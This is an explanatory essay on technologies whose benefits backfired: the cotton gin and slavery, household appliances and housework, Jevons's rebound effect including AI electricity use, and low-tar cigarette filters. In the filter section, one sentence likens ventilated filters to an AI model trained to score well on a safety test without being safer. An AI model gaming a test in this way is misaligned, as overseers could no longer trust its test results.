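### How much of this did the gin cause?

British inventors mechanised the making of yarn and cloth during the eighteenth century, so British mills needed far more raw cotton. *Slavery and the new history of capitalism* argues that Britain's industrial growth was well established by the 1790s, when American cotton began to arrive. The gin therefore did not create this demand. Commonplace's essay argues that British demand did far more to expand cotton growing than any method of cleaning cotton. Its main evidence is that the United States had become Britain's largest supplier by 1802, supposedly too early for Whitney's gin to have had much effect. But AI Impacts reports that most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, which would have been soon enough to matter.

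AI Impacts has a different reason for doubt, which is that American cotton production was growing about as fast just before 1793 as just after, so the gin had no obvious effect on the trend. This is suggestive, but the production figures begin only in 1790, and evidence for earlier years comes from patchy export records.

Planters also needed land, and the US government obtained much of it by force. In the 1830s it expelled the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Muscogee and Seminole nations from the Southeast. The Eli Whitney Museum estimates that at least 60,000 people made the journey west and that more than 8,000 died on the way. Federal land auctions and easy credit then helped settlers buy land, according to CCCOnline's *The Rise of “King” Cotton*. The expulsion was a political decision, but the gin probably added to the pressure for it because the prospect of growing cotton made the land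 more valuable.

Even with enough demand and land, planters could not have produced the crop of 1860 without a fast way to clean it. If workers cleaned five pounds each a day by hand, two billion pounds would have taken 400 million working days, the full-time work of about 1.3 million people, or a third of everyone enslaved in the country. At fifty pounds each a day, it would have taken about 130,000 people.

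But somebody else would probably have supplied a fast gin if Whitney had not. Eve had already built one, and in 1796 Hodgen Holmes of Georgia patented an improved version of Whitney's design that used circular saws. AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. On that estimate, Whitney did not make the cotton boom possible, but he may have brought it forward by some years. That would have done grave harm to the people sold south in those years.

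The gin also cannot explain why enslaved people did the work, since free farmers could have grown cotton with the same machine. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, thinks it is unclear whether the South grew more cotton under slavery than free family farmers would have grown on the same land. If planters had needed to hire free workers, greater demand for labour would have tended to raise wages. Under slavery it raised the price of enslaved people, and their owners kept the gain. According to the Freedom Center, some planters who might have considered freeing people decided that they were now too valuable. This is the most plausible way the gin strengthened slavery, although nobody can say how many people would otherwise have gone free.

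The gin therefore passes part of the test for backfire. Whitney meant it to save labour in cotton, but total labour in cotton rose by much more than any estimate of what planters would have demanded if cleaning had stayed slow. The fifteen-fold rise in cotton labour greatly overstates how much the gin increased the total work enslaved people did, because many of those who picked cotton in 1860 would otherwise have worked in tobacco or rice. The growth of slavery is a separate harm, which Whitney never set out to reduce.

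### Housework after the washing machine

Between about 1920 and 1960, American households acquired washing machines, vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and gas or electric stoves. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in "Less Work For Mother?" (*Invention & Technology*, 1987) that full-time housewives still did fifty to sixty hours of housework a week, about as much as their grandmothers had.

One of Cowan's explanations was that standards rose. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year began to vacuum them every week. Men stopped wearing detachable collars and cuffs, so somebody had to wash and iron the whole shirt. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. If the load grew tenfold while the hours barely changed, the time per pound fell by about nine tenths,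 and the extra washing used up the saving.

Cowan also argued that the machines helped move work onto the housewife. In many families that had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, she did the washing herself, unpaid, once they owned a machine. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of domestic servants fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million, or from one for every 11 households to one for every 17. Cars had a similar effect. Grocers and bakers stopped delivering, doctors stopped visiting, and housewives drove to them instead. A time-use expert whom Cowan quotes estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

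"Time Spent in Housework", a 1974 *Scientific American* article by the sociologist Joann Vanek, supplies the figures most often used to support the argument that labour-saving machines created more labour. An online essay on household appliances gives Vanek's totals for full-time housewives as 52 hours a week in 1924 and 55 in 1966.

These totals leave out women with paid jobs, who did much less housework. By Cowan's figures, employed wives did about 35 hours of it a week, and the share of married women in the workforce rose from 24.8 per cent in 1950 to 50.1 per cent in 1980. If housewives had done 55 hours a week throughout and employed wives 35, the average for all married women would still have fallen from 50 hours to 45, because more of them had jobs.

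In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, the economist Ramey (2009) combined old time diaries with modern surveys to cover the whole population. Unpaid work at home by women of prime working age fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another twelve between 1965 and 2005. Men's rose by thirteen hours a week over the whole period. The average for the entire population increased slightly.

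Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the diaries behind Vanek's early figures, which farm women and other homemakers kept for the US Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932. Vanek had worked from published tables, but many of the original diaries survive in the National Archives. Comparing these with recent diaries, Gershuny and Harms found that the time women spent cooking and cleaning had fallen continuously, and that more time on childcare and shopping offset only part of the saving. Most of the change came from changes in how women behaved, rather than from smaller families or women taking jobs, and the researchers attribute those changes partly to labour-saving machines.

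Total unpaid housework per person held roughly steady over the century, with women doing less and men more. This total excludes servants' work. If each servant worked sixty hours a week in 1910, servants added about five and a half hours a week for every household in the country. Most of that paid work later disappeared, so the total labour of running a home probably fell more than unpaid housework did.

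The machines probably helped, because servants were becoming scarce for other reasons too, including the immigration restrictions of the 1920s. Without a washing machine, a woman who had lost her laundress would have had to scrub the clothes herself or put up with dirtier ones. An hour of housework also became less exhausting, though not at once. An early home economist strapped a device for measuring energy use to a student's back and found that vacuuming a carpet took more effort than sweeping it with a stiff broom, although the vacuum cleaner removed more dirt.

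## Efficient engines and the rebound effect

When an engine does the same work with less coal, the work becomes cheaper and people find more of it for engines to do. This can use up the fuel saved, much as families with washing machines spent much of the time they saved on washing more clothes. Energy economists call the share of the expected saving lost in this way the rebound effect. If it exceeds 100 per cent, the efficient engine has backfired and increased total fuel use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons thought this was normal in industry. Most economists who have measured the effect since then have found it to be much smaller, but their best measurements come from households and drivers rather than industry.

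### Jevons on coal and iron

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons warned that Britain would use up its cheap coal. He argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would raise coal consumption, and called the hope that they would make the coal last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas." He applied this argument to factories, furnaces and engines, and treated coal burned at home as a different matter.

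Jevons used the example of a blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, its owner's profits rise and attract investors, who build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, buyers take more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the more efficient furnaces save. Even if coal use did not rise within one industry, he thought cheap iron would stimulate other industries that burned coal.

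Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", Jevons wrote. Later engineers made engines that were worth running. The old atmospheric engines raised an average of 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. James Watt's improved engine raised 21.6 million pounds, and the best engine on Jevons's list raised 80 million. Mine owners used the cheaper power to pump out flooded pits and reach more coal. Jevons expected further improvements to bring steam to ploughing and above all to shipping, where an engine that needs less coal also leaves more room for cargo.

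Jevons's best figures come from Scotland, where ironmasters began around 1830 to heat the air they blew into their furnaces. This "hot blast" cut the coal needed for a ton of pig iron from seven tons to two or two and a half. Scottish output rose from 37,500 tons in 1830 to 1,160,000 in 1863. At seven tons of coal per ton of iron in 1830 and two in 1863, coal use rose from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000, almost nine times as much. Jevons put the increase at tenfold.

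Some of this rise in coal use would have happened anyway, and Jevons's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Scottish iron output grew from 20,000 tons in 1820 to 37,500 in 1830, or about 6.5 per cent a year. Had it kept growing at that rate with the old furnaces, it would have reached about 300,000 tons by 1863 and required 2.1 million tons of coal. Actual use was 2.3 million tons, or 2.9 million if each ton of iron took two and a half tons of coal. On this estimate, the hot blast raised coal use by between a tenth and two fifths. That is still a backfire, but far smaller than the ninefold rise suggests.

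A trend based on two figures is uncertain, and if output would have grown by 7 per cent a year instead of 6.5, the lower estimate becomes a small saving. The hot blast does seem to have sped up Scottish ironmaking, because output grew more than fivefold between 1830 and 1839. But Jevons also reported that total British iron output had grown at a nearly constant rate since 1788, so some of Scotland's growth may have come at the expense of ironworks in England and Wales. If so, some of the coal burned in Scotland replaced coal that those ironworks would have burned.

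### The elasticity condition

Whether a more efficient engine increases total fuel use depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, η. If η is 0.3, a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by about 0.3 per cent.

Let ε stand for efficiency, the amount of useful service that each unit of energy provides, such as miles per litre of petrol. If a unit of energy costs *P*, a unit of service costs *P*/ε. With a constant elasticity, and with the price of energy and everything else unchanged, the amount of service people use varies as

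service ∝ ε^η

Each unit of service needs only 1/ε units of energy, so

energy ∝ ε^η × (1/ε) = ε^(η − 1)

Energy use therefore falls when η is below 1 and rises when η is above 1. When η is 1, people keep spending the same amount on the service, and energy use does not change. The table gives the results of doubling efficiency, which would halve energy use if nobody changed their behaviour.

| Elasticity (η) | Energy use compared with before | Share of the expected saving lost |
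|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 123% | 146% |

For small improvements, the share lost equals the elasticity η, so economists often read a value of 0.3 as a rebound of 30 per cent. The condition is equivalent to the earlier break-even rule, under which use of the service grows just enough to cancel the gain when η is 1.

The formula assumes that energy is the whole cost of the service, which it rarely is. Suppose coal accounts for a quarter of the price of iron. Using 1 per cent less coal per ton then lowers the price by only a quarter of 1 per cent, and demand for iron would need an elasticity above 4 for coal use to rise. Backfire is therefore much less likely for most products than the formula implies.

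Elasticity also changes as prices fall. A family that can already afford to keep its house warm has little reason to buy more heat, so it responds less to further price drops. But a lower price can make a new use worthwhile, as when engines became cheap enough to drain mines that their owners had abandoned.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) reviewed the evidence on the size of the rebound effect in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*. They illustrate the definition with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if people respond by using 1 kilowatt-hour more, the rebound is 10 per cent.

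Someone who buys a car that needs less petrol may drive more, which is direct rebound. They may also spend some of the money they save on a flight, and the fuel for that flight is indirect rebound. Economy-wide rebound occurs when whole markets adjust. When American cars need less petrol, the world price of oil falls and people in other countries buy more. Industries that use a lot of energy may also grow faster than others once they can do more with the same amount of it, and an invention may spread to other industries, for instance when car makers adopt light materials that engineers developed for aircraft.

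Researchers usually measure direct rebound by looking at how people respond when the price of petrol or electricity changes. They assume that drivers respond to cheaper miles in the same way whether petrol is cheaper or the car is more efficient. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because drivers see the price of petrol every time they fill up but may hardly notice a gain in efficiency. Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the studies with the most reliable methods, most of them American, and concluded that direct rebound is generally between 5 and 40 per cent, with most results between 5 and 25. A German study found 46 per cent, perhaps because Germans have better public transport and can more easily choose whether to drive. The response also varies over time. In the United States the elasticity of petrol demand was between 0.21 and 0.34 in the late 1970s but below 0.08 in the early 2000s.

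Trials in people's homes measure how households respond to an efficient machine itself. In one, the economist Lucas Davis studied households that received efficient washing machines and found an elasticity of only 0.06. The new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, and families put more into each load.

A Mexican programme paid people to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent after a household replaced its refrigerator, and it rose after a household replaced its air conditioner. But the new appliances may have been bigger or quieter as well as more efficient, and the owners had received money. The result therefore shows that a subsidy for efficient appliances can raise electricity use, but it does not necessarily show that efficiency itself can.

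Most recent estimates of the indirect rebound, which comes from people spending the money they save on other things, lie between 5 and 15 per cent. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that the total rebound from all consumer responses is usually 20 to 40 per cent.

The rebound through the world oil price depends on how both producers and buyers respond to price. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, extra consumption offsets about 30 per cent of the saving. It offsets about 76 per cent if the demand elasticity is 0.6 and the supply elasticity is only 0.2, meaning that producers barely cut output when the price falls. This effect alone can never offset the whole saving, because the price stays lower only as long as the world is buying less oil than before.

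Gillingham and colleagues do not expect total rebound to exceed 60 per cent in most cases, though they call this a subjective assessment. They found no convincing evidence of backfire across a whole economy. They also regard most rebound as a benefit, since people value a cooler house or an extra trip, unless the pollution does more damage than the extra use is worth.

### Why the estimates disagree

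A 2021 review by Paul Brockway and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that economy-wide effects are large. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A study of how far people drive leaves out their holidays, the oil market and the growth of industry, so it nearly always produces a smaller figure than a study of the whole economy. Most reliable studies also cover only a few months or years, and over a longer period people can move house, buy different machines or start new businesses.

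Nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy, so researchers use computer models, whose assumptions can determine the results in advance. A 1992 model by the economist Harry Saunders could produce backfire because it treated energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for all other goods. A model in which factories must combine energy, labour and machinery in fixed proportions would produce no rebound. Simulations of the British economy have given results ranging from larger savings than expected to massive backfire. As a guide, Gillingham and colleagues suggest two estimates of the effect on economic growth, 11 per cent for Britain and, for the world, 21 per cent by 2020 rising to 41 per cent by 2030. They think effects of this kind are probably small, because factories generally can't easily replace other inputs with energy.

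Using historical data avoids these assumptions but makes it hard to identify causes. Lamps have become far more efficient over the past two centuries, and people now use far more artificial light. In 2010 Jeff Tsao and colleagues used historical data on lighting to argue that such gains can increase energy use. But people also became much richer, and electric light was cleaner and more convenient than candles or gas, so they would have bought more light even if lamps had not become more efficient. Gillingham and colleagues reject the study as evidence of backfire for that reason.

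The household studies are strong evidence that a more efficient car or washing machine will save energy. They are much less relevant to Jevons's claim, which excluded coal used in homes. An ironmaster who cuts costs can take customers from competitors, build another furnace and sell to industries that did not previously use iron, while a household has a limited amount of clothes to wash. Backfire is therefore more plausible for a new industrial technology with many potential uses than for a home appliance. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the best methods do not work on an entire industry.

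### Electricity for AI computing

Computing for artificial intelligence (AI) resembles Jevons's engines more than it does a household appliance, because developers are still finding new uses for AI models. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten every year. Even so, electricity use by the world's data centres, where AI models run, rose by 17 per cent in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours, and use by centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world electricity demand.

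*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) treats the growth in sales of AI processors as a case of direct rebound. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million of these processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the hardware was becoming more efficient. The paper uses these figures to dispute a 2022 forecast by David Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models would "plateau, then shrink". That forecast does look too optimistic. But Nvidia could have sold more processors because AI models had become more useful, so the sales figures cannot establish that efficiency caused the growth.

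Data centres have also taken on much more work before without a matching rise in energy use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a period in which their workload rose by 340 per cent while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70 per cent, so each unit of work took 61 to 73 per cent less energy. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of soaring electricity use during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s proved wrong, partly because forecasters had not allowed for better data centres, but they say AI will not necessarily follow the same course.

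The most direct evidence on cause comes from how customers respond to price changes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases of language models through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. They made a preliminary estimate of short-run price elasticity of just above 1 and concluded that there is limited scope for the effect Jevons described.

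An estimate so close to 1 leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold and prices fall by the same factor. With an elasticity of 1.1, electricity use rises by 26 per cent, but with 0.9 it falls by 21 per cent. If some of the response came from customers switching between models, total demand is less elastic than the estimate. In practice, prices also reflect the cost of chips and buildings, so saving electricity alone lowers them by a smaller factor.

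If the elasticity is about 1, efficiency gains in AI leave electricity use roughly unchanged in the short run, whereas in the household studies most of the saving remained. Most of the 50 per cent rise in 2025 would then have had other causes.

The rise in electricity use has many other causes. The IEA reports that the number of people using the major providers' models tripled in a year, while the providers' revenue grew fivefold. If those people had done the same tasks as before, at a tenth of the energy, electricity use would have fallen by 70 per cent. It rose by half instead, so electricity use per person must have been about five times what that calculation implies. Heavier tasks, more tasks per person and the training of new models could all account for the difference. Technology companies are also building ahead of demand. The largest spent more than $400 billion on capital projects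 in 2025, much of it on data centres.

The electricity AI uses depends heavily on the task. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would take less than 1 per cent of the electricity that data centres now use. Making a video, working through a hard problem at length or running an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a text answer. Kauf (2026) argues in *Key questions on energy and AI* that the projected growth in electricity use implies a surge in new uses such as agents. Today's data centres already use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Demand for text is limited, much like demand for heat in a warm house, but an agent can work without anyone reading what it produces.

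Efficiency is probably partly responsible for these new uses. In a later version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. An agent task that now costs one dollar would have cost about a thousand dollars, which few customers would have paid. Like Savery's engine, agents at the old price would have used little energy because hardly anyone would have run them. A short-run elasticity mostly misses this effect because it measures how customers respond before new products and businesses have time to develop. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that cheaper computing has consistently led to larger models and new applications, and has rarely reduced total energy use.

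This makes it quite plausible that AI now uses more electricity than it would have if chips and models had never become more efficient, but nobody has shown it. Developers determined to build powerful models might have spent just as much running less efficient chips, and might then have used as much electricity for less computing.

For the next few years, supply may matter more than demand. The IEA describes a scramble for chips and grid connections, and expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. A company that can't get a larger grid connection will probably use more efficient chips to do more computing with the same electricity. In that case, efficiency would neither reduce electricity use nor increase it by much, however elastic demand is.

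AI also affects energy use outside data centres. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google research that found AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4 per cent. But *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns of a "spare time rebound effect", in which people use the time AI saves them for activities that consume resources. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. It also estimates that if companies widely adopted existing uses of AI, this could save 13 exajoules of energy by then, nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030.

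## Filtered cigarettes and false reassurance

Unlike efficient steam engines, which did burn less coal for each job, many low-tar cigarettes delivered much less tar only when a machine smoked them. People drew far more tar from them than the machine did, but for decades health officials relied on the machine measurements and advised smokers who could not quit to switch to low-tar brands. If this reassured people who would otherwise have quit, filters may have caused deaths.

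Critics say that cigarette filters failed to protect smokers, changed the kind of lung cancer smokers get, and raised the total number of deaths by keeping people smoking. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Cancer reports and the switch to filters

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that people with lung cancer were much more likely to be heavy smokers than other patients were. In 1953 an American team produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar, the sticky particles in smoke. Manufacturers responded with filters and made explicit health claims for many early brands. *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtered cigarettes rose from 1.4 per cent of American sales in 1952 to more than 40 per cent by the end of the decade.

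Lorillard launched one of the new brands, Kent, in 1952 and advertised its "Micronite" filter as a protection for health. Until 1956 the filter contained crocidolite, a form of asbestos that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In the 1990s researchers used a machine to smoke cigarettes from surviving packs and found asbestos fibres in the smoke. The early Kent filter may therefore have increased smokers' risk of lung cancer, though nobody knows how many it harmed.

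Most later filters were made of cellulose acetate, a plastic, and scientists had reason to expect them to help. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm, as *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts. *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis*, a 1970 paper, predicted that smokers would be less likely to develop lung cancer than smokers in 1950 had been, unless they smoked more cigarettes.

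Cigarettes improved by the official measure, their tar rating. *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris, Thun and colleagues, 2004) puts the average rating of an American cigarette at about 37 milligrams in 1950, 22 in 1967 and 13 in 1990. By 1992, brands rated at 15 milligrams or less had 69 per cent of the market, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 7*.

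### How a ventilated filter lowers the reading

The US Federal Trade Commission used a smoking machine to produce its tar ratings. Once a minute, the machine drew a 35-millilitre puff over two seconds, until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and a pad collected the tar.

In the late 1960s manufacturers began to put tiny holes in the filter. When a testing machine draws on a ventilated cigarette, air enters through the holes and mixes with the smoke. If that air makes up half of a 35-millilitre puff, only 17.5 millilitres come through the burning tobacco, and the machine collects roughly half as much tar.

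Smokers can still get their usual dose of nicotine in several ways. They can cover the holes in the filter with their lips or fingers, which keeps air from diluting the smoke. They can also take larger puffs. If half of each puff is air, a 70-millilitre puff still contains 35 millilitres of smoke. Other ways are to puff more often, hold the smoke in the lungs for longer or light more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. It differs from risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. A smoker can compensate for missing nicotine without thinking about danger.

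Smokers of light cigarettes could compensate by extracting more of the nicotine in the tobacco. *Reduced nicotine content cigarettes in smokers of low socioeconomic status* puts the nicotine in a typical cigarette at 8 to 9 milligrams, of which the smoker takes in about one. Light cigarettes contained about as much as regular ones. Compensation would be much harder if the tobacco in each cigarette held only half a milligram, a level that researchers have proposed as too low to sustain addiction.

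Measurements of smokers confirmed that they compensated. In 2001 the British psychologist Martin Jarvis and colleagues estimated nicotine intake from cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in smokers' saliva:

| Brands | Nicotine per cigarette, by machine | Nicotine per cigarette, in smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratings | 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg |
| Highest ratings | 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg |

Although the machine readings differ by a factor of 6.5, the smokers' intakes differ by only 12 per cent. Hecht's *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens* also found that smokers of American "regular" (above 14.5 milligrams of tar), "light" (6.5 to 14.5) and "ultralight" (below 6.5) brands took in similar amounts of the carcinogens measured.

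Ventilation holes in filters were only one reason the tar ratings fell. In the Philip Morris records that Cummings and colleagues analysed, a Marlboro's reading dropped from 27 milligrams in 1960 to 17 in 1975, when its filter still had no ventilation. By then the cigarette contained less tobacco, and other manufacturers also changed their paper and tobacco. It is unclear how quickly manufacturers adopted the holes. CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes* says that at least 94 per cent of cigarettes had them by 1982, but the Philip Morris records list no ventilation in Kool or Newport, two popular menthol brands, even in 1990.

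A product's results on a test run under fixed conditions can improve without any fall in harm if people use the product differently. The gap between test results and actual harm tends to widen once manufacturers compete on the results, because they gain as much from a change that affects only the test as from one that helps the customer. The same problem can arise when developers train an AI model to do well on a safety test. Lower readings for cigarettes could still have meant somewhat less disease, but only studies of smokers' health could settle whether they did.

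### Did filters protect smokers?

In 2001 the National Cancer Institute published Monograph 13, a review of the scientific literature and of documents tobacco companies had released in lawsuits. It found no convincing evidence that half a century of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. David Burns, one of the scientists behind the review, told CancerNetwork that manufacturers were by then advertising 87 per cent of American cigarettes as low in tar. Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said health advocates had for decades told smokers, "if you can't quit, switch".

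Harris and colleagues then tested low-tar brands directly, in a study of about 940,000 American adults. In 1982 the participants reported whether they smoked and, if so, which brand. Over the next six years, 4,028 of them died of lung cancer. The researchers compared death rates with those of people who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes, after adjusting for age, education, diet, occupation and other differences.

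| Brand smoked in 1982 | Risk for men | Risk for women |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 22 mg or more | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Medium tar, 15–21 mg | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Low tar, 8–14 mg | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Very low tar, 7 mg or less | 1.17 | 0.98 |

The small differences among the filtered brands could easily be due to chance. But people who had quit between the ages of 35 and 54 had about a quarter of the baseline risk.

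Most of these smokers had started on stronger cigarettes, and the very-low-tar group had smoked their current brand for only four to five years on average. The study therefore could not show what happens to people who smoke low-tar cigarettes from their teens. But the result hardly changed among people who had smoked one brand for at least ten years. Low-tar smokers were also more likely to quit later, which should have made their brands look safer than they were.

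The top row of the table shows that smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes had a lower risk of lung cancer than smokers of unfiltered ones, by 31 per cent among men and 39 per cent among women. Cummings and colleagues explain this partly by the smaller amount of tobacco in filtered cigarettes. In 1980 the six filtered brands they studied contained about 12 per cent less tobacco, on average, than the three unfiltered brands. If risk rises in proportion to the tobacco burned, this accounts for only about a third of the gap. Smokers of unfiltered cigarettes may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure, but the filter itself may have helped a little.

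This pattern may also explain why older research seemed to favour low-tar cigarettes. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* combined 14 estimates from nine studies and put the lung cancer risk in the highest tar group at 1.42 times that in the lowest. That difference could arise if risk falls steadily with tar, but also if it drops once, between unfiltered and filtered cigarettes, and then stays level, which is consistent with Harris and colleagues' results.

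National trends are harder to interpret. *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* attributes the decline to lower tar, but it compares whole populations, and few women in its youngest groups had died of the disease. In Britain, where many smokers switched to filters in the early 1970s, lung cancer deaths among younger men had fallen significantly by the early 1980s, but the total had not changed and the rate among women was still rising. *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*, a 1984 paper, contrasts these trends with a study of British doctors in which quitting cut the risk by four fifths within twelve years.

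Smoking also causes diseases other than lung cancer. Thun and Burns note in *Health impact of “reduced yield” cigarettes* that some studies found less lung cancer among smokers of these brands but no reduction in other diseases. There is strong evidence that low-tar brands failed to protect people who were already smoking filtered cigarettes but, at least for lung cancer, weaker evidence that the filter itself gives no protection.

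### A different kind of lung cancer

As filters spread, the most common type of lung cancer changed. Squamous cell carcinoma usually starts in the large central airways, and adenocarcinoma usually in the smaller airways further out. *Post-puff respiration measures on smokers of different tar yield cigarettes* reports that the United States had about 18 squamous cancers for every adenocarcinoma in 1950, but only 1.3 by 1995. Adenocarcinoma was also becoming more common in absolute terms. It was more strongly linked to smoking in the cohort that Harris and colleagues studied than in an earlier one that the American Cancer Society followed from 1960 to 1972.

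In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in the design and composition of cigarettes had raised smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma. There was only suggestive evidence that the changes responsible were ventilated filters and higher levels of nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens found in tobacco.

In *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2017), Song, Benowitz, Berman and colleagues reviewed 3,284 publications, as well as company documents, and made a stronger case against the ventilation holes. Ventilation changes how tobacco burns, which increases some toxic substances in the smoke. It also lets smokers inhale more smoke to get their nicotine, and may carry that smoke to the cells where adenocarcinomas begin. However, blood and urine tests show roughly the same exposure whether or not the filter is ventilated. Song and colleagues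 reply that these tests do not measure what reaches the lung. That is a fair answer, but a central step in their argument still lacks direct evidence.

The tobacco itself may be to blame instead. Manufacturers used blends with more nitrate in filtered cigarettes, which could have increased the nitrosamines in the smoke. Both changes reached smokers in the same product, so their effects are hard to separate.

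*Filter cigarette smoking and lung cancer risk* compared 356 Japanese male smokers who had lung cancer with 162 who did not. Men who had smoked only filtered cigarettes had a lower risk of both squamous cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma than other smokers, and the reduction was larger for squamous cell carcinoma. A filter that mainly prevented squamous cell carcinomas would make adenocarcinomas a larger share of the total without causing any. Among men under 54, however, the filter-only smokers had more adenocarcinoma. The groups were small, but this pattern would be expected if newer cigarettes were causing adenocarcinoma.

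Adenocarcinoma now accounts for 45.6 per cent of new lung cancers in men worldwide and 59.7 per cent in women, according to *Conditional dependence of the “male–SCC, female–ADC” teaching heuristic in lung cancer*. Much of the recent growth in its share has causes other than cigarette design, including exposure to air pollution and the decline of smoking, which has reduced squamous cancers. Redesigned cigarettes probably gave some smokers adenocarcinoma, but it is less certain that the ventilation holes in their filters were responsible. Even if they were, the new design raised total lung cancer only if the adenocarcinomas it caused outnumbered the squamous cancers it prevented.

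### Did filters keep people smoking?

Showing that filters raised total deaths requires evidence that people smoked more, or for longer, because of them. *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke*, a US survey, found that 43 per cent of the smokers reached by telephone said they had changed brand or style to reduce their risk. But smokers who switched would not necessarily have quit otherwise.

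The most damaging figures come from a 2003 survey of 30,800 people who had smoked in the previous year. Those who had at some point switched to a lighter cigarette were more likely than other smokers to have tried to quit that year (51 per cent against 41), but much less likely to have recently quit and stayed off cigarettes for at least 90 days (4.3 per cent against 7.0). If those rates continued, switchers would go on smoking for an average of about 23 years and the others for about 14. Switching would then lengthen smoking by a factor of 1.6, which would outweigh even a 35 per cent cut in the harm from each year of smoking.

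That calculation assumes that switching caused the whole difference, which is doubtful. Smokers who find quitting hard may try light cigarettes because they have already failed to quit. The survey also asked why people had switched, and those who switched only to reduce harm were no less likely to quit than people who had never switched. If false reassurance were the main cause, this group should have shown the difference most clearly.

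In another study, which followed smokers over time, 19 per cent of those smoking regular cigarettes and 8 per cent of those smoking lights moved to a lower-tar category between 1989 and 1991. Those who switched wanted to quit more than those who didn't, but afterwards they were neither more nor less likely to try or to succeed. Myers, in a 2003 statement for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, took this to mean that low-tar cigarettes may have undermined the motivation of the smokers keenest to quit. That is possible, since smokers who are keener to quit might be expected to do so more often. But a stated wish to quit is a poor guide to success, and the result was the same whether or not people believed that low-tar cigarettes were safer.

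Harris and colleagues' data suggest the opposite. Among about 30,000 of their smokers followed up in 1992, those who had smoked low-tar and very-low-tar brands ten years earlier were more likely to have quit. These smokers were also better educated and more likely to take vitamins, so they may have cared more about their health, and the result does not show that low-tar cigarettes help people quit. In New Zealand, *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* found that smokers of light cigarettes were more likely to be planning to quit and more confident that they could, but no more likely to have tried.

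None of these studies covers the 1950s, when filters were new. American cigarette consumption per adult fell by nearly a tenth between 1952 and 1954 as the cancer reports spread. It recovered while smokers were switching to filters, and peaked in 1963. The timing fits the idea that filters reassured people who might have quit. But manufacturers were also advertising heavily and more women were taking up smoking, so consumption might have recovered without filters.

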